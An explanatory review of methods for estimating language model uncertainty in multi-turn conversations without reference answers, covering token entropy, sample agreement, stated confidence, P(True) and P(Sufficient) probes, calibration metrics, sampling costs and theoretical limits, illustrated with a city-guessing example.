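# Estimating language model uncertainty in multi-turn dialogue without reference answers

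## What uncertainty means in a conversation, and how a measure of it is tested

Uncertainty quantification for language models is the study of how to give a model's reply a number that indicates how far people can rely on it. Chatbots write false statements as fluently as true ones. A usable number would let a system hold back a doubtful reply, pass it to a person for checking, or ask the user a question before answering. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues, 2025) surveys white-box methods, which need a model's internal probabilities or activations, and black-box methods, which need only its text. Most of this research concerns single questions, but in a conversation a system has to recalculate the number at every turn, usually with no correct answer to check against.

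### Tokens, turns and histories

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0, it always picks the most probable token. With sampling, the same conversation can lead to a different reply on every run.

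A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. The history of a reply is everything in the conversation before it, which includes the user's latest message and the model's own earlier replies. Write h for the history and s₁ to sₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give for a single question and which carries over directly to a history:

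P(s | h) = P(s₁ | h) × P(s₂ | h, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | h, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Further tokens can only lower the product, so a long, correct reply may be less probable than a short, wrong one.

### Uncertainty and confidence

Uncertainty is how spread out the model's possible replies are, given the conversation history. Confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely one particular reply is to be correct. Liu and colleagues note that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably, and that the two quantities can diverge.

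If a user asks for any prime number below 20, sampled replies may spread over all eight, so uncertainty is high even though each reply should get a confidence near 1. If 97 out of 100 samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, uncertainty is low, but a stray sample that names Sydney should get almost no confidence. Low uncertainty also does not guarantee truth, because a model that learned a false date in training can repeat it in all 100 samples.

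### Three sources of doubt

A model's replies to the same prompt can vary because the model lacks a fact, the user has left something out, or the request has many good answers.

A model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. A pupil might ask, for example, which energy changes take place in a battery-powered flashlight. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to a multiple-choice question of this kind. Five correctly started from chemical energy, which a battery stores, and five started from electrical energy. If the pupil then adds that the flashlight is small and red, there is no reason to expect the answers to agree more.

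A model's sampled answers can also disagree because the user has left out information. For example, a user asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, and some samples name Robert Borden while others name Arthur Meighen. Both men held the office that year, with Meighen succeeding Borden in July. The conversation is underspecified, meaning that the user has not yet said enough to fix the answer. More historical knowledge would not help the model choose between the two, but a second message saying "I mean in December" would settle it.

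A user who asks for a name for a grey kitten may get Ash, Pebble or Misty. If the user then asks for another suggestion, the possible replies will vary just as much. All of these replies are acceptable, so the variation doesn't indicate error.

Machine-learning researchers traditionally call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from the input itself aleatoric. Liu and colleagues consider these two categories too few for language models and add uncertainty that arises during multi-step reasoning and uncertainty that appears as variation between samples. The source matters in practice because it determines whether to look the fact up, ask the user, or simply answer, and a measure of spread alone can have the same value in all three cases.

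Nan and colleagues tried to identify the source of uncertainty from the pattern of disagreement. A second model read the ten answers and labelled the cause as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. They then clarified each question and sampled again. Spread fell sharply where the label was ambiguity and hardly changed where it was a knowledge gap. They worked with single questions and had to write the clarifications for them, whereas in a conversation the user's next message often supplies the clarification.

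### What "without reference answers" covers

A reference answer is a known correct answer or an ideal response used to grade a reply. A signal is label-free if it is calculated without one. It may use the conversation history, the token probabilities, repeated samples, or a second model's reading of those samples. Nearly all researchers still use reference answers afterwards to test whether the signal works.

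Some common techniques require examples labelled as correct or incorrect. These include training a separate model to predict correctness and rescaling raw scores to match the accuracy observed on the labelled examples. Choosing a cut-off by looking at which answers turned out wrong also uses labels, even if the underlying score does not.

Marking the answers introduces error into the tests. Researchers mark free-form text using human annotators, a second language model as judge, or word overlap with a reference text, and Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of method can strongly affect an experiment's conclusions.

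### Ranking and calibration

A signal can be good at sorting right answers from wrong ones and still carry misleading numbers, so studies usually run two tests.

The ranking test checks whether the signal ranks positive cases above negative ones. Depending on the study, a positive case is a correct answer, an error, or an underspecified conversation. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly selected positive case ranks above a randomly selected negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

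Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. Of all answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out among several variants. It sorts n answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

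ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here are five invented answers that pass one test and fail the other.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.97 | yes |
| C | 0.95 | yes |
| D | 0.93 | no |
| E | 0.91 | no |

The correct answer has the higher score in all six pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, so AUROC is 1. With bins a tenth wide, all five answers fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.95 and their accuracy is 0.60, so ECE is 0.35. A system that shows users every answer scoring above 0.9 would show both errors. A cut-off at 0.94 would remove them, but finding it requires answers already marked correct or wrong. A signal that assigns 0.60 to all five answers has the reverse problem. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for picking out the errors.

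The same thing happens with real data. Nan and colleagues compared signals for Llama3-8B on grade-school maths problems. A score based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.056, and self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree, had an ECE of 0.054, so the two were almost equally well calibrated. But self-consistency was much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.891 compared with 0.694 for the token-probability score.

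Some signals, such as entropy, have no natural scale from 0 to 1, so only the ranking test applies to them directly. AUROC and ECE can also cover different sets of replies. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for example, counts refusals as zero confidence when computing AUROC but leaves them out of ECE.

### Why conversation is a separate problem

The right level of confidence is fixed for a single question but changes over the course of a conversation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* that confidence should rise as the user supplies useful information, and that methods built for single questions had mostly not had to meet this requirement. Accuracy also changes during a conversation, and it often falls.

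The main evidence for that comes from a study by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026). *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* takes tasks that normally arrive in one message and splits each into pieces, called shards. One example, from the study's 2025 preprint, is a word problem about a boy making snowballs. The first shard asks how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later shards add that his sister is the opponent, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The obvious answer before the melting is mentioned is three hours, but the melting raises the correct answer to five.

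In a sharded conversation, a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one shard of the instruction per turn. The model under test gets no hint that more is coming and can reply in any way. Software extracts and scores any attempt at an answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. The researchers compared this with two single-message controls, the original instruction and a bulleted list of all the shards. They tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, table captions and document summaries, and solving maths problems. They ran each model on each instruction ten times per setting, for more than 200,000 conversations.

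Performance in sharded conversations was on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. The bulleted list kept 95.1% of the original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the sharded setting, because a model could make several attempts and got credit for the best.

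Laban and colleagues then split the loss into aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, roughly its best case. Unreliability is the distance between the 90th and the 10th percentile. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six of the ten runs, its average drops to 60 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could mostly still do the tasks but did them much less dependably. With the temperature set to 0 for both user and model, unreliability was still around 30 points, which the researchers attributed to small early differences that grow over the turns.

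They describe the set-up as a stress test. The user is artificial, the tasks have analytical solutions, and everything is in English. They expect real conversations to go worse, though the experiment cannot show that.

### Where the effect stands in late 2026

The loss is smaller on the strongest recent models but has not gone away. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the experiment, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

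Other groups have changed both the models and the procedure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers and put the shards in a logical order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used all six tasks at temperature 0 and scored only the final reply. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations from a partly different set of benchmarks. Their rows in the table below come from three-turn versions in which the user only adds details.

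| Study | Model | Tasks | Drop from single message, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o | six | 28 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | four | 44 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | four | 34 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | six | 19 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | six | 21 |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.5 | six | 16 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | six | 14 |
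| Tack and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | maths | 3 |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | database queries | 4 |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | web search | 19 |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | software engineering | 6 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in procedure between studies. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original study and 19 in the replication by Li and colleagues. The fairest comparison between models is within that replication, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, a real but modest improvement over GPT-4o. The maths results also suggest that procedure matters. GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on sharded grade-school problems in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, while the older GPT 5.1 lost only one point on problems from the same collection when Tack and colleagues tested it in three-turn conversations. Tack and colleagues' test became much harder when the user also revised details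 and switched tasks, and GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths.

The choice of control also affects the result. In *SCB* (2026), a test of speech models, all four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower on sharded tasks than on the same shards joined together. But GPT-4o Realtime scored higher on sharded tasks (76.6%) than on the original instructions (70.0%).

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The follow-ups may be harder questions, so this drop is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks.

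Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu and colleagues argue that models misread what users want because the conversation lacks the needed information, and that larger models cannot fix this. But when a second model rewrote the transcript as one clear request, using rules drawn from a few earlier failures, GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. Much of the information must therefore have been in the transcript already. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also provides evidence against a fixed limit, because training models on their own single-message behaviour closed most of the gap on the same benchmark.

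Part of the trouble comes from the model's own earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures turned into successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes turned into failures. Scores rose by under 3 points on average across all tasks, but they rose by 22 on tool calls and fell by 13 on code. A wrong guess at turn two becomes part of the history at turn five, so samples drawn at turn five may all agree on a wrong answer, hiding the model's uncertainty. Running the whole conversation ten times would reveal this uncertainty, but a deployed system has only one conversation to work with.

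## Signals computed from the model's own outputs

Four kinds of signal are common. A system can use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, compare several sampled replies, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or measure the probability the model gives to one option of a yes-or-no question about its answer.

A guessing game shows how these signals differ. Zhang and colleagues built dialogues in which a model has to name a secret city from clues. In one dialogue, the city is Bogor in Indonesia, and the clues are Asia, inland, tropical and Southeast Asia. The table shows those clues spread over three turns, with ten invented samples per turn.

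| Turn | New clues | Ten sampled guesses | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asia | Delhi 3, Tokyo 3, Beijing 2, Bangkok 2 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
| 2 | inland, tropical | Chiang Mai 6, Vientiane 2, Bengaluru 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Southeast Asia | Chiang Mai 9, Bogor 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Entropy here is −Σ p ln p, in nats, where p is each city's share of the samples. It is 0 for ten identical guesses and 2.30 for ten different ones. Both right-hand columns suggest growing certainty, but by turn 3 the model has nearly settled on the wrong city. Chiang Mai fits all four clues, but so do Vientiane, Phnom Penh and Bogor.

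### Token probabilities

The length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. For a reply of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, after history h, it is

exp( (1/n) × Σ log P(sᵢ | h, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

For a three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71. Nan and colleagues call this score perplexity, a word that usually means its reciprocal (1.41 here). *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses the same word for the average negative log-probability (0.34).

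Dividing a reply's log-probability by its length removes the bias against long replies. It also assumes that longer replies are no more uncertain than short ones. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this is only sometimes true. In the paper's tests, dividing by length made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where answers vary in length, but no difference on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

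Token entropy also takes in the tokens the model did not choose. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σ P(v | h, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) × log P(v | h, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival holds the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If five rivals hold 0.1 each, it is 1.50, though the likelihood of the chosen token is the same. Mean token entropy averages Hₜ over the reply.

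Averaging over tokens can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose the model answers the city question in a sentence of eight tokens, seven with probability 0.99 and one, the city, with a probability equal to its share of the samples. Over the three turns, the length-normalized likelihood of the city name alone rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, while that of the whole sentence rises only from 0.85 to 0.93 to 0.98. Mean token entropy falls from 0.22 to 0.09 nats, while the maximum falls from 1.37 to 0.33. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compared methods on 12 models that take both images and text, also found that maximum token entropy worked better than the average.

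Token signals also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content, a weakness that the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. If a model splits its probability between "It is Delhi" and "My guess is Delhi", entropy is high at the first token even though both answers name the same city.

### Agreement between samples

Self-consistency turns m sampled answers into a confidence for answer a:

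confidence(a) = (number of samples equal to a) / m

Zhang and colleagues draw 20 samples and score the answer the model actually gave, while Nan and colleagues score the most common answer. At turn 3 of the city game, if the user sees the reply "Bogor", the first method gives 0.1. The second gives 0.9, which is the score for Chiang Mai, the most common answer.

Entropy over the samples uses the whole split and not just its largest part. Splits of 6, 4 and of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a top share of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. With free text, though, a program first has to decide which answers count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. Their procedure has three steps:

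1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Put two replies in one group if each logically implies the other. A smaller language model, trained to recognise implication, makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group c and compute the entropy over groups, −Σ P(c | h) × log P(c | h).

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two strings, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33. A system without access to these probabilities can use each group's share of the samples instead, as in the city table.

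The grouping model needs the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing. In a conversation it would also need the relevant history, since the meaning of a reply such as "the second one" depends on that history. When checked against 300 hand-labelled cases, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an early open model family, with ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for questions it got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting distinct meanings. A sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best ranking. Temperature changes how much the answers vary, so an entropy measured at 0.5 is not comparable with one measured at 1.

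Agreement between samples doesn't show why they agree. The 9 to 1 split at turn 3 could occur because the clues leave only one candidate, or because the model defaults to Chiang Mai whenever the dialogue contains "inland Southeast Asia".

### A stated percentage

The simplest black-box signal is the probability a model states for its own answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied this signal because training on human preferences seemed to have made chat models' token probabilities overconfident. When GPT-3.5 gave an answer and a probability together, the stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.140 when confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, lowered ECE on science exam questions from 0.234 to 0.065.

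Zhang and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in a separate call after the answer. The prompt repeats the conversation and the proposed answer and ends with the question "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model must reply with a number from 0 to 100. In a second version, it must write an analysis first.

Later tests are less favourable. In the multimodal comparison, 80.7% of the stated confidences that software could read were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and 9.6% of replies did not follow the format. Larger models fixed neither problem. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, and an ECE of 0.42 for a seven-billion-parameter model on trivia and search questions. Having the model reason first raised AUROC to 0.66.

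In the city game, a model could output a confidence of 95% at all three turns while the number of different cities among its sampled guesses fell from four to two, because the stated percentage isn't calculated from the sample counts.

### The P(True) and P(Sufficient) probes

A probe is a follow-up question with fixed options, and its signal is the probability the model gives to an option rather than the text of its reply. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced P(True). The model is given the question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to A.

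Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 0.5. Adding 20 examples improved calibration a good deal, but those examples need labels showing whether each answer is correct. Listing five sampled answers to the same question before asking whether one of them is true requires no labels. This helped significantly on short answers and less on code and maths solutions.

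Zhang and colleagues proposed P(Sufficient) for underspecified conversations. They instruct the model to consider only the information and hints given so far, then ask whether that information "sufficiently entail[s] that the correct answer is exactly" the one the model gave. Option A is yes. Option B covers cases where the information is insufficient, leaves other answers possible, or contradicts the answer. P(Sufficient) is the probability the model assigns to A.

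At turn 3 of the city game, a perfect judge who knew the secret city would pick "False" for Chiang Mai and "True" for Bogor. It would pick "insufficient" for both, because the clues do not single out either city. A lucky guess such as Bogor should therefore score high on P(True) and low on P(Sufficient).

P(Sufficient) is therefore not quite a confidence. If three in ten guesses at turn 1 are right, a calibrated confidence is 0.3, but the correct answer to whether the information so far is sufficient is no. Zhang and colleagues still compare P(Sufficient) with accuracy, and in their dialogues it generally tracked the arrival of clues better than P(True) did.

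### How the families compare

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that need only text, using four models and four dataset settings. No method was consistently best, though methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) show how large the gain from combining self-consistency and stated confidence can be. Their combined score is the plain average of the two. They tested it on 17 tasks with three open models that write out long reasoning before answering. The table gives AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

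| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining self-consistency with the model's stated confidence works better with two samples than either signal alone does with eight. One likely reason is that the stated percentages break ties in self-consistency. Two answers either agree or disagree, so their self-consistency can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves most answers tied.

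How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. Kuhn and colleagues found that it performed far worse than semantic entropy on OPT. For a model of one billion parameters, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a ranking score of 76.9 out of 100 for semantic entropy on one benchmark, 60.4 for stated probability and 52.3 for P(True). On another benchmark, all three scored between 47 and 54. In the multimodal comparison, P(True) came second overall to kernel language entropy and matched it on the largest models. Kernel language entropy is a relative of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. It had the best AUROC on 11 of 12 models, though maximum token entropy was only 0.04 to 0.09 behind. P(True) still had an ECE of at least 0.25, so its ranking was more useful than its raw values. Kadavath and colleagues also found that self-evaluation improved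 with model size. Together, these results make P(True) a reasonable choice for large models but a poor one for small models.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning does not always improve uncertainty estimates. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues) compared semantic entropy with entropy computed from length-normalised sample probabilities, without grouping. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, semantic entropy scored higher on CoQA (0.734 against 0.720) but lower on questions about news articles (0.701 against 0.718).

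These comparisons mostly use single questions and leave open whether a signal moves correctly as a conversation unfolds.

### Access and cost

The next table lists what a service has to return for each signal and the extra work at every turn, with m sampled replies.

| Signal | Required access | Extra work per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | probability of each written token | none |
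| Mean token entropy | probabilities of the alternatives as well | none |
| Self-consistency | text | m replies |
| Semantic entropy | text; token probabilities optional | m replies and up to m(m − 1)/2 comparisons |
| Stated percentage | text | one short call, or none if the reply includes it |
| P(True), P(Sufficient) | probability of one token | one short call each |

Drawing ten samples per turn adds 200 replies to a 20-turn conversation. Comparing their meanings, which requires at most 45 comparisons per turn, takes little compute by comparison because a small model does it. Bu and colleagues report that a sampling method took about 25 hours on datasets that their own single-pass method processed in one. The sampling method drew five replies per question, which accounts for a factor of about five, and other overhead accounts for the rest. Their faster method reads the model's internal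 activations, which most commercial services do not expose. Sampling takes even more compute with reasoning models, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample.

Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial services do not return token probabilities. A system can then estimate a probe's result by repeating the probe. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) computes P(True) as the share of "true" verdicts over several calls, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) implements both this version and the one based on token probability. Repetition requires more calls and gives a coarser estimate, since five calls can produce only six values.

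Entropy has a similar fallback. *ST-EVO* (2026), a method for organising teams of AI agents, normally uses token entropy to guide them. Replacing this with entropy over five sampled answers lowered accuracy by 1.20 points, but accuracy was still 1.15 points higher than with no entropy signal, so the fallback kept about half of the benefit.

Other services return only the most probable tokens at each position. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that the limit at OpenAI and DeepSeek was 20 in November 2025, and that entropy computed from such a list is probably slightly too low. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held 95 to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. Its method rescales those 20 values to sum to 1 before computing entropy.

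*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives an upper bound on the entropy missing from the listed tokens. It spreads the leftover probability Q evenly over the R unlisted tokens that the software could still sample, which gives −Q × log(Q/R). If sampling is restricted to the top 50 tokens and 20 are listed, R is 30. A leftover of 5% then adds at most 0.32 nats at one position, and a leftover of 0.3% adds at most 0.03. The larger figure is as big as the whole entropy at turn 3 of the city game, so leaving out the unlisted tokens can matter when a system compares small entropies.

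### Long replies

A user cannot tell from a single uncertainty score which part of a long reply to doubt. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote biographies that each contained about 20 separate claims. Sampling several biographies and comparing them as wholes does not solve this problem, because no two will match in every detail.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, short for interrogative uncertainty quantification, score each claim separately. They also address a subtler problem. A model may give a historical figure the wrong profession and then write a life story to fit it. Several sampled biographies can share the error, yet when the model gets a separate question about the person's profession, its answers vary. The method works as follows:

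1. The model writes five long replies to the same prompt and splits each into short claims.
2. For each claim, the software computes support, the share of the five replies that imply the claim.
3. The model turns each claim into at most three short questions and answers them several times in a fresh session, without the long reply in view.
4. The model estimates what percentage of those answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction.
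5. A weight adds up the unfaithfulness of the claim and of earlier claims, with more distant ones counting exponentially less, and the final score multiplies support by this weight.

It is unclear why the published formula multiplies support, which is higher for safer claims, by a weight that is higher for riskier ones. As a result, a claim that no reply supports and a claim with no contradictions can both score 0. The formula is worth checking against the released code before reusing the method.

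The researchers tested six models on biographies and on encyclopaedic topics, with Wikipedia as the reference. Average AUROC on the biographies was 0.638 for maximum token entropy, 0.833 for support alone and 0.864 for the full method. On the other topics, they were 0.543, 0.723 and 0.740. Most of the improvement over token entropy therefore comes from splitting the reply and checking each claim against the other samples, while the questioning adds 0.02 to 0.03 to AUROC.

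To achieve that last gain, the procedure generated more than 61,000 short answers for 485 GPT-4o replies, about 126 per reply, which is hard to justify at every turn of a live conversation. A fresh session also removes the user's earlier messages, so in a dialogue each short question would have to restate the facts the user supplied. Otherwise the answers would vary because the model was missing those facts, not because it lacked knowledge of the subject.

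### How many samples are enough

A handful of samples is often enough to rank right answers above wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were enough in many cases, and Tian and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in GPT-3.5's calibration when they went from 10 samples to 20. These results are averages over many questions, but a live system has to judge one turn of one conversation, where errors in the estimate matter more.

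Entropy computed from sample shares is too low on average, because a small sample misses rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds this bias in semantic entropy at typical sample sizes. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives a classical formula for the shortfall, which is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats for r possible answers and a large number of samples n. In turn 1 of the city game, with four cities and ten samples, this correction adds 0.15 nats and raises the estimate to 1.52. The maximum entropy for four cities is 1.39 nats, so either the correction is too large at ten samples or the model could name cities that the sample missed.

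Another correction uses the missing mass, the probability that the next sample will be an answer not yet seen. The standard Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. This is 0 at turns 1 and 2 and 0.1 at turn 3, where "Bogor" appeared once. *SENECA* (2026) describes an entropy estimator by Chao and Shen that scales the observed shares down by this proportion and adjusts for the chance that the set of samples would miss each answer. The estimator raises the three entropies from 1.37, 0.95 and 0.33 to 1.46, 1.03 and 0.53. The correction is largest at turn 3, which looked most certain, but it may be too large there because *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* warns that such estimators overshoot when a very rare answer appears early by chance.

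The other error is random noise. At turn 2, a top share of 0.6 from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15. Forty samples would halve it, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) confirmed this rule for language models in *Forking Fast*. To track how a model's likely answer changes within one piece of reasoning, they stopped the text at successive points, sampled many continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. When they varied the number of samples, the error shrank with a fitted exponent of −0.49, against −0.5 in theory.

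They also reduced the number of samples needed. With hundreds of samples per point, they saw that the distribution of final answers barely changes over long stretches of text and shifts abruptly at a few places, which they call forking points. Their method detects the likely shifts, splits the text there, and pools samples from neighbouring points within each stretch, giving nearer points more weight. On Llama-3-8B, with points four tokens apart, five pooled samples per point were as accurate as 25 unpooled ones, and 30 were as accurate as about 100. At 100 samples per point, pooling did not improve accuracy.

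The evidence comes from 100 multiple-choice questions and two eight-billion-parameter models. At the largest jumps, pooling was slightly worse than the raw counts. In development tests, the method's 90% error ranges covered the true value only 48 to 64% of the time. The method suits points within a single long reply. Pooling samples across the turns of a conversation would be riskier, because a useful clue from the user causes the kind of jump that pooling blurs.

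## What theory says a signal can reveal without answers

At turn 3 of the city game, nine of the ten sampled guesses named Chiang Mai, but the secret city was Bogor. Another player could choose Chiang Mai as the secret city and give the same four clues. The model would receive the same messages in both games, so any score computed from its outputs would be the same, even though "Chiang Mai" would be wrong in the first game and right in the second.

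### Why no signal can be right every time

This is a non-identifiability argument, meaning that the available data cannot identify which of two situations is the real one. It has four steps:

1. A model's output probabilities depend only on the model and the history.
2. The same model can meet the same history in two situations where different answers are correct.
3. A label-free signal uses only the history and the model's outputs, so it has the same value in both situations. Random sampling can change the value from run to run, but the chance of each value is the same in both.
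4. A signal that rates an answer as correct in both situations is wrong in one of them, and so is a signal that rates it as incorrect in both.

Step 2 is obvious for a guessing game but less so for facts, because if a bridge had opened in a different year, the training text would normally be different too. But one exception is enough for the argument, such as a fact that nobody wrote down or a date that every source copied from the same mistaken book.

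*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) applies this reasoning to invented sources. Its example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded on mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Suppose the model must do the right thing with probability at least 1 − ε in each case. Its output probabilities are the same in both cases, so its probabilities of reporting the conclusion and of declining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is impossible when ε is below 0.5, because the total would exceed 1.

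Token entropy has the same limit, although the paper presents it as a solution because a person who reads only the text does not see it. Token probabilities also depend only on the model and the history, so they too are identical in both situations. Entropy can still perform better on average than features of the text. Mason and Anand tested four small models on 200 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned things such as invented people or future events. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, and no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which means it was usually higher on fabrications. Entropy failed in the same way on citations, where it was lower for invented references than for real ones.

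The argument rules out a guarantee, but a signal can still be useful on average. If the secret city is Chiang Mai in 30 of 100 games with these clues, a confidence of 0.3 in that answer is perfectly calibrated. Finding that number requires either answers from past games or an assumption about how players choose cities. Ranking answers by reliability requires less information, because the signal only has to be lower, on the whole, where errors are more common.

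A model could also recognise that the clues are insufficient, because that is true in both games. *SILICA* (2026), a test in which models learn invented languages from examples, makes this idea exact. Its software lists every candidate dictionary and grammar that fits the examples so far. If all the remaining candidates give the same answer to a question, the examples determine that answer. Otherwise, no learner can guarantee the right one. In an ordinary conversation nobody has a complete list of candidates, so P(Sufficient) relies on the model to generate them, and a model that has not learned about Bogor may wrongly treat the clues as sufficient.

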